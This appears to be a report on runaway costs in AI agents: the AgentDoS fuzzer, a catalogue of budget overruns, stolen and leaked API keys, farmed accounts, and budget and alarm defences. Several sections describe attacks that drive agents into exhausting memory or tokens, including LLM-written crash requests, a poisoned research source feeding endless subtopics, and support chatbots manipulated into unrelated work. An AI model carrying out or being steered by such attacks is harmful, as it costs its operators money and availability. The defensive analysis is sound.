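AgentDoS first analyses the agent's source code to find places that store data in memory or write to disk without a size limit, and that outsiders' input might reach. It also works out when the agent frees the space, which may be after one reply, at the end of the conversation or never. If the agent frees memory after each reply, a single request has to exhaust it, but data that the agent never deletes can build up over many small requests.

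A language model then writes a request aimed at one of these places. AgentDoS sends it, records what the agent does, and scores the request:

*S* = 0.5*F* + 0.5*R* − *N*,

where *F* measures how close the request came to the targeted code, *R* is the percentage of the computer's memory or disk that it used, and *N* is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected it. The model rewrites the request with the highest score, and the cycle repeats. A request that uses 20% of the memory gains 10 points, which ten selections cancel out. This penalty keeps the search from getting stuck on one promising request. AgentDoS reports a fault when the agent stops responding.

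### Thirty-six faults in sixteen agents

Luo and colleagues ran AgentDoS on 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown faults in 16 of them. They reviewed every fault by hand and found no false alarms, as expected, since AgentDoS reports a fault only after the agent has failed. They gave each agent the minimum hardware it required, so an agent on a larger computer would take longer to fail under some of the same requests.

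AgentFuzz, an earlier tool designed for a different kind of security flaw, found three of the 36. A version of AgentDoS that could not rewrite its requests found 16, so finding more than half of the 36 depended on the rewriting.

The paper's detection rate of 94.7% is much too optimistic. It counts 36 faults found and two missed, but the two misses come from a random sample of 103 of the roughly 1,989 places that AgentDoS examined and did not flag. If the rest of those places contain faults at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about

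(2 / 103) × 1,989 ≈ 39 faults,

and its detection rate was 36 / 75, or 48%. Because the sample contained only two misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. AgentDoS is still worth running, since it took about six hours and $44 per agent, but a clean result would not show that an agent has no such faults.

The researchers reported all 36 faults to the developers. Fifteen, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope or SuperAGI, received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. AutoGPT had let users fill the disk with downloads. It now limits each download to 100 megabytes and each working folder to 1 gigabyte, and deletes the folder when the task ends. Other developers were still working on fixes when the paper went to press. Some limits are hard to set because an agent that reviews scientific literature, for example, may need to download many papers.

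These faults use up memory and disk space, not tokens, so they are evidence of crashes rather than large bills. The same search could look for expensive requests if *R* measured dollars, which a developer can calculate from the token counts the model's provider returns with each reply. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Sixty-three overruns reported by users

Evidence about real bills comes mostly from complaints. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public bug trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidate issues, and in 63 of those a user described an actual overrun. Most of the other 47 were developers' admissions that their software had no working budget feature, or users' requests for one.

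Khan describes the overruns as benign, so all 63 appear to be accidents. As with OWASP's incident counts, this doesn't show that attacks are rare, because victims would have little reason to report them in a project's bug tracker. The catalogue also can't show how often agents overspend, since Khan searched for reports of overspending.

| Main cause | Entries, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
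| Missing or wrong figures for usage and cost | 22 |
| Input that keeps growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature, or a broken one | 12 |
| Several agents working on one task | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The causes are only a rough guide. A second person classified the entries independently, and Khan measured their agreement as

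κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of entries on which they agreed and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the type of report κ was 0.84, but for the cause it was only 0.44, partly because many overruns had more than one. An agent may retry a failed step, for example, because the software ignored the setting that limits retries.

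One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days when Anthropic's Claude Code got stuck in a loop, condensing its own history. Developers often fixed these faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user paid for it.

Smaller overruns are common. In a survey by the market research company IDC (2026), 67% of enterprises had exceeded their budget for agents by more than 10% in the previous 12 months, though only 5.4% had exceeded it by more than half. Many of these companies may simply have used their agents more than they had planned.

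### Checking the budget before each call

Khan argues that one simple limit would have contained the cost of every kind of overrun in the catalogue, though it would not have fixed the underlying faults. Before each call to the model, the host reserves the most that the call could cost:

reserve = (input tokens × input price) + (maximum output tokens × output price).

If the reserve is more than the money left, the host doesn't make the call. Suppose the shop's agent has $0.03 left for a conversation, and its next call has 10,000 input tokens and can produce up to 2,000 output tokens. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices given earlier, the reserve is $0.02 for input plus $0.02 for output, or $0.04, so the host doesn't make the call. When a call costs less than its reserve, the host returns the difference to the budget.

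Many existing tools, like the limits that Zhang and colleagues tested, add up the cost only after each call, so one call can push the total over the limit. Khan gave five existing setups a task that kept failing and a budget of two cents. Two added up the cost after each call, and three limited only the number of steps. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while Khan's own software never did. The runs were nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one observation per setup, but the result is expected because none of the five checks the cost before a call.

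Because steps vary in cost, an application that limits only the number of steps can exceed its budget by much more than the cost of one call. In a separate test of such limits, spending reached about 14 times the intended amount on one provider's models.

A company doesn't need special software to enforce a budget. With one agent, a four-line counter using the same cost estimates worked as well as Khan's program. Several agents sharing a budget need more care. Khan gave three agents a budget large enough for only two of their calls. In all 30 trials, the three agents checked the budget at the same moment, found enough money left and went ahead. Making them reserve money one at a time prevented the overrun in every trial.

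Reserving the maximum would also block calls that the shop could afford when its budget is tight, because the default estimates averaged about six times the calls' actual cost. Costs are especially hard to estimate for models that reason at length before answering, since the customer pays for reasoning tokens that the usual output limit may not cover.

The check also depends on accurate usage figures. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real usage. Two-thirds of the 1,000 sessions exceeded their budget, and the average overspend across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth of the usage, every session exceeded its budget, by an average of 138%. Correcting the count against the true bill after every third call reduced the average overspend to 23%, but a company can do this only if billing data arrives that quickly.

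### Stolen keys

A budget in the shop's software doesn't limit a thief who has the shop's access key, because the thief calls the provider directly. The losses from stolen keys are also far larger than those in Khan's catalogue.

Google's threat researchers and its security company Mandiant investigated several thefts of model access in 2026, and these are the best-documented cases. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The thief was supplying a service that resells access to models for about $60 a month. The bill was a by-product of the theft, since the reseller wanted the computation and had no interest in harming the victim.

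A smaller company may not survive such a bill. In February 2026, a three-person software business in Mexico reported that someone had used its Gemini API key to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The company normally spent $180 a month. Google initially indicated that the charges would stand. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relies on the victim's account on Reddit.

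Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* describes a possible reason for such thefts. Some Google keys originally only identified a project to services such as Google Maps, so developers left them visible in web pages. If a developer later added Gemini to the project, anyone who copied the key could make model calls billed to that project. Truffle Security, which looks for exposed credentials, found 2,863 active keys of this kind on the public internet. Google says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from using Gemini.

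A theft can also go unnoticed when nobody expects a bill. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that thieves used about $600,000 of credits belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, and the theft went undiscovered for weeks. A company with free credits should therefore monitor them as closely as it monitors spending.

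### Farmed accounts

Some people run up a bill by opening accounts to collect free or discounted usage, without stealing a key. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI product for product managers. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (2026), she reports losing tens of thousands of dollars this way over the past year. Fraudsters farmed free trials, resold promotional codes and passed other people's requests through the product. One connected a custom MCP tool and used the product for computation around the clock.

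Vo now uses a model to classify suspected fraud in real time, and has also ended free trials. That was an expensive choice for a young product, which suggests the technical defences were not enough on their own.

Limits on each conversation help little here. If the shop offered every new account $2 of free usage, a fraudster with 5,000 accounts could take $10,000 without exceeding any account's limit. The shop would have to link the accounts, for example by shared payment card or device, or offer less free usage.

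### Hostile inputs

There is much less evidence of large bills from hostile prompts or documents. The security company Bitsight calls such attacks "token torching". As of July 2026, it had not seen a confirmed case, according to IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*. Bitsight researcher Emma Stevens had found 275 results on hidden and criminal websites in which people discussed such attacks or claimed to have carried them out, but none offered proof.

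The closest later report is from November 2026, when Help Net Security quoted Google's researchers as saying that people had manipulated customer-support chatbots into doing unrelated work, such as writing code. This is a real case of hostile prompts making a company pay for computation, and it applies directly to the online shop. However, the researchers call it low-level theft, and the people doing it wanted free work.

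A September 2026 demonstration by the security company Forcepoint shows how a larger attack might work. Its research agent read a poisoned source that kept supplying more subtopics to investigate. An agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, SC Media reports. An agent with a budget for calls, a limit on how far it could follow subtopics and an automatic cut-off made one call at a cost of $0.02.

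Forcepoint chose the $0.02 price per call and the 500-call maximum that produce the $10 total. The tool was also simulated, and Forcepoint had not seen this kind of attack on a real company. The demonstration shows that the limits can stop a runaway agent, but not what an attack would cost. A useful follow-up would measure how much legitimate research the protected agent could still complete.

Stevens recommends limiting how many requests each user can send, but this does not stop a user from sending a few very expensive ones. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) reports attacks that still worked under strict rate limits because a single prompt could make a model generate text almost endlessly.

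Adding checks can also increase the bill, because an attacker can make a guardrail that uses a language model do excessive work, as *From Shield to Target* (2026) demonstrates.

### Tests before release and alarms in use

The shop can test for some causes of a large bill before release. Others show up only in records of real use.

| Source of the bill | What to test before release | What to watch for in use |
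|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | A test tool that returns very long or never-ending results | Conversations that cost far more than similar ones |
| The agent's own loop | A tool that keeps failing; several agents sharing one budget | Repeated calls; many conversations reaching their limits |
| Stolen key | Whether any key is public, and whether each has a spending cap | Charges that the shop's own logs don't explain |
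| Farmed accounts | How much one free account can spend | New accounts that share a card, device or pattern of use |

The first two tests should run alongside ordinary long tasks, so that the shop also learns how often its limits stop useful work. The shop should also test what happens when usage figures are missing, because a budget that treats a missing figure as zero would never run out. Khan notes that usage figures can go missing when a customer closes the page while the model is still writing.

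In *Token Torching*, Stevens points out that wasteful requests can look like real work, so a company must know what its usual requests consume before it can set a useful alarm. A user who normally sends three to five requests a day and then sends 75 in an hour is easy to spot. But Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms. The shop should therefore also raise an alarm when a request of any size uses one of its keys from an unfamiliar computer.

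Timing matters because the shop has two sources of data. Its host can record token counts as soon as each reply arrives, but sees only its own calls. A stolen key's calls appear only in the provider's records, and billing data can lag behind use by hours. The loss before the shop acts is roughly

loss = spending per hour × (billing delay + time to respond).

If the billing data arrives six hours late and somebody disables the key an hour later, charges accrue for seven hours. At the Mexican company's average rate of about $1,715 an hour, the loss would be about $12,000. At the rate in the Mandiant case, at least $125,000 an hour, it would be at least $875,000, nearly the whole bill in that case.

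An alert based on billing data would therefore have saved the Mexican company most of its money, but would have come too late to help the other victim much. A hard cap that the provider enforces on each key works better, as long as the provider counts usage as it happens. Buyers should check for such a cap, because some products called budgets only send a message. Tom's Hardware reports that Google Cloud's budget alerts notified customers of their spending, while AI Studio users could set quotas on requests.

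Forcepoint's Jyotika Singh told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review prompts or agent designs. The shop should therefore assign one person on each shift to watch for these alerts, with the authority to disable a key without waiting for approval.
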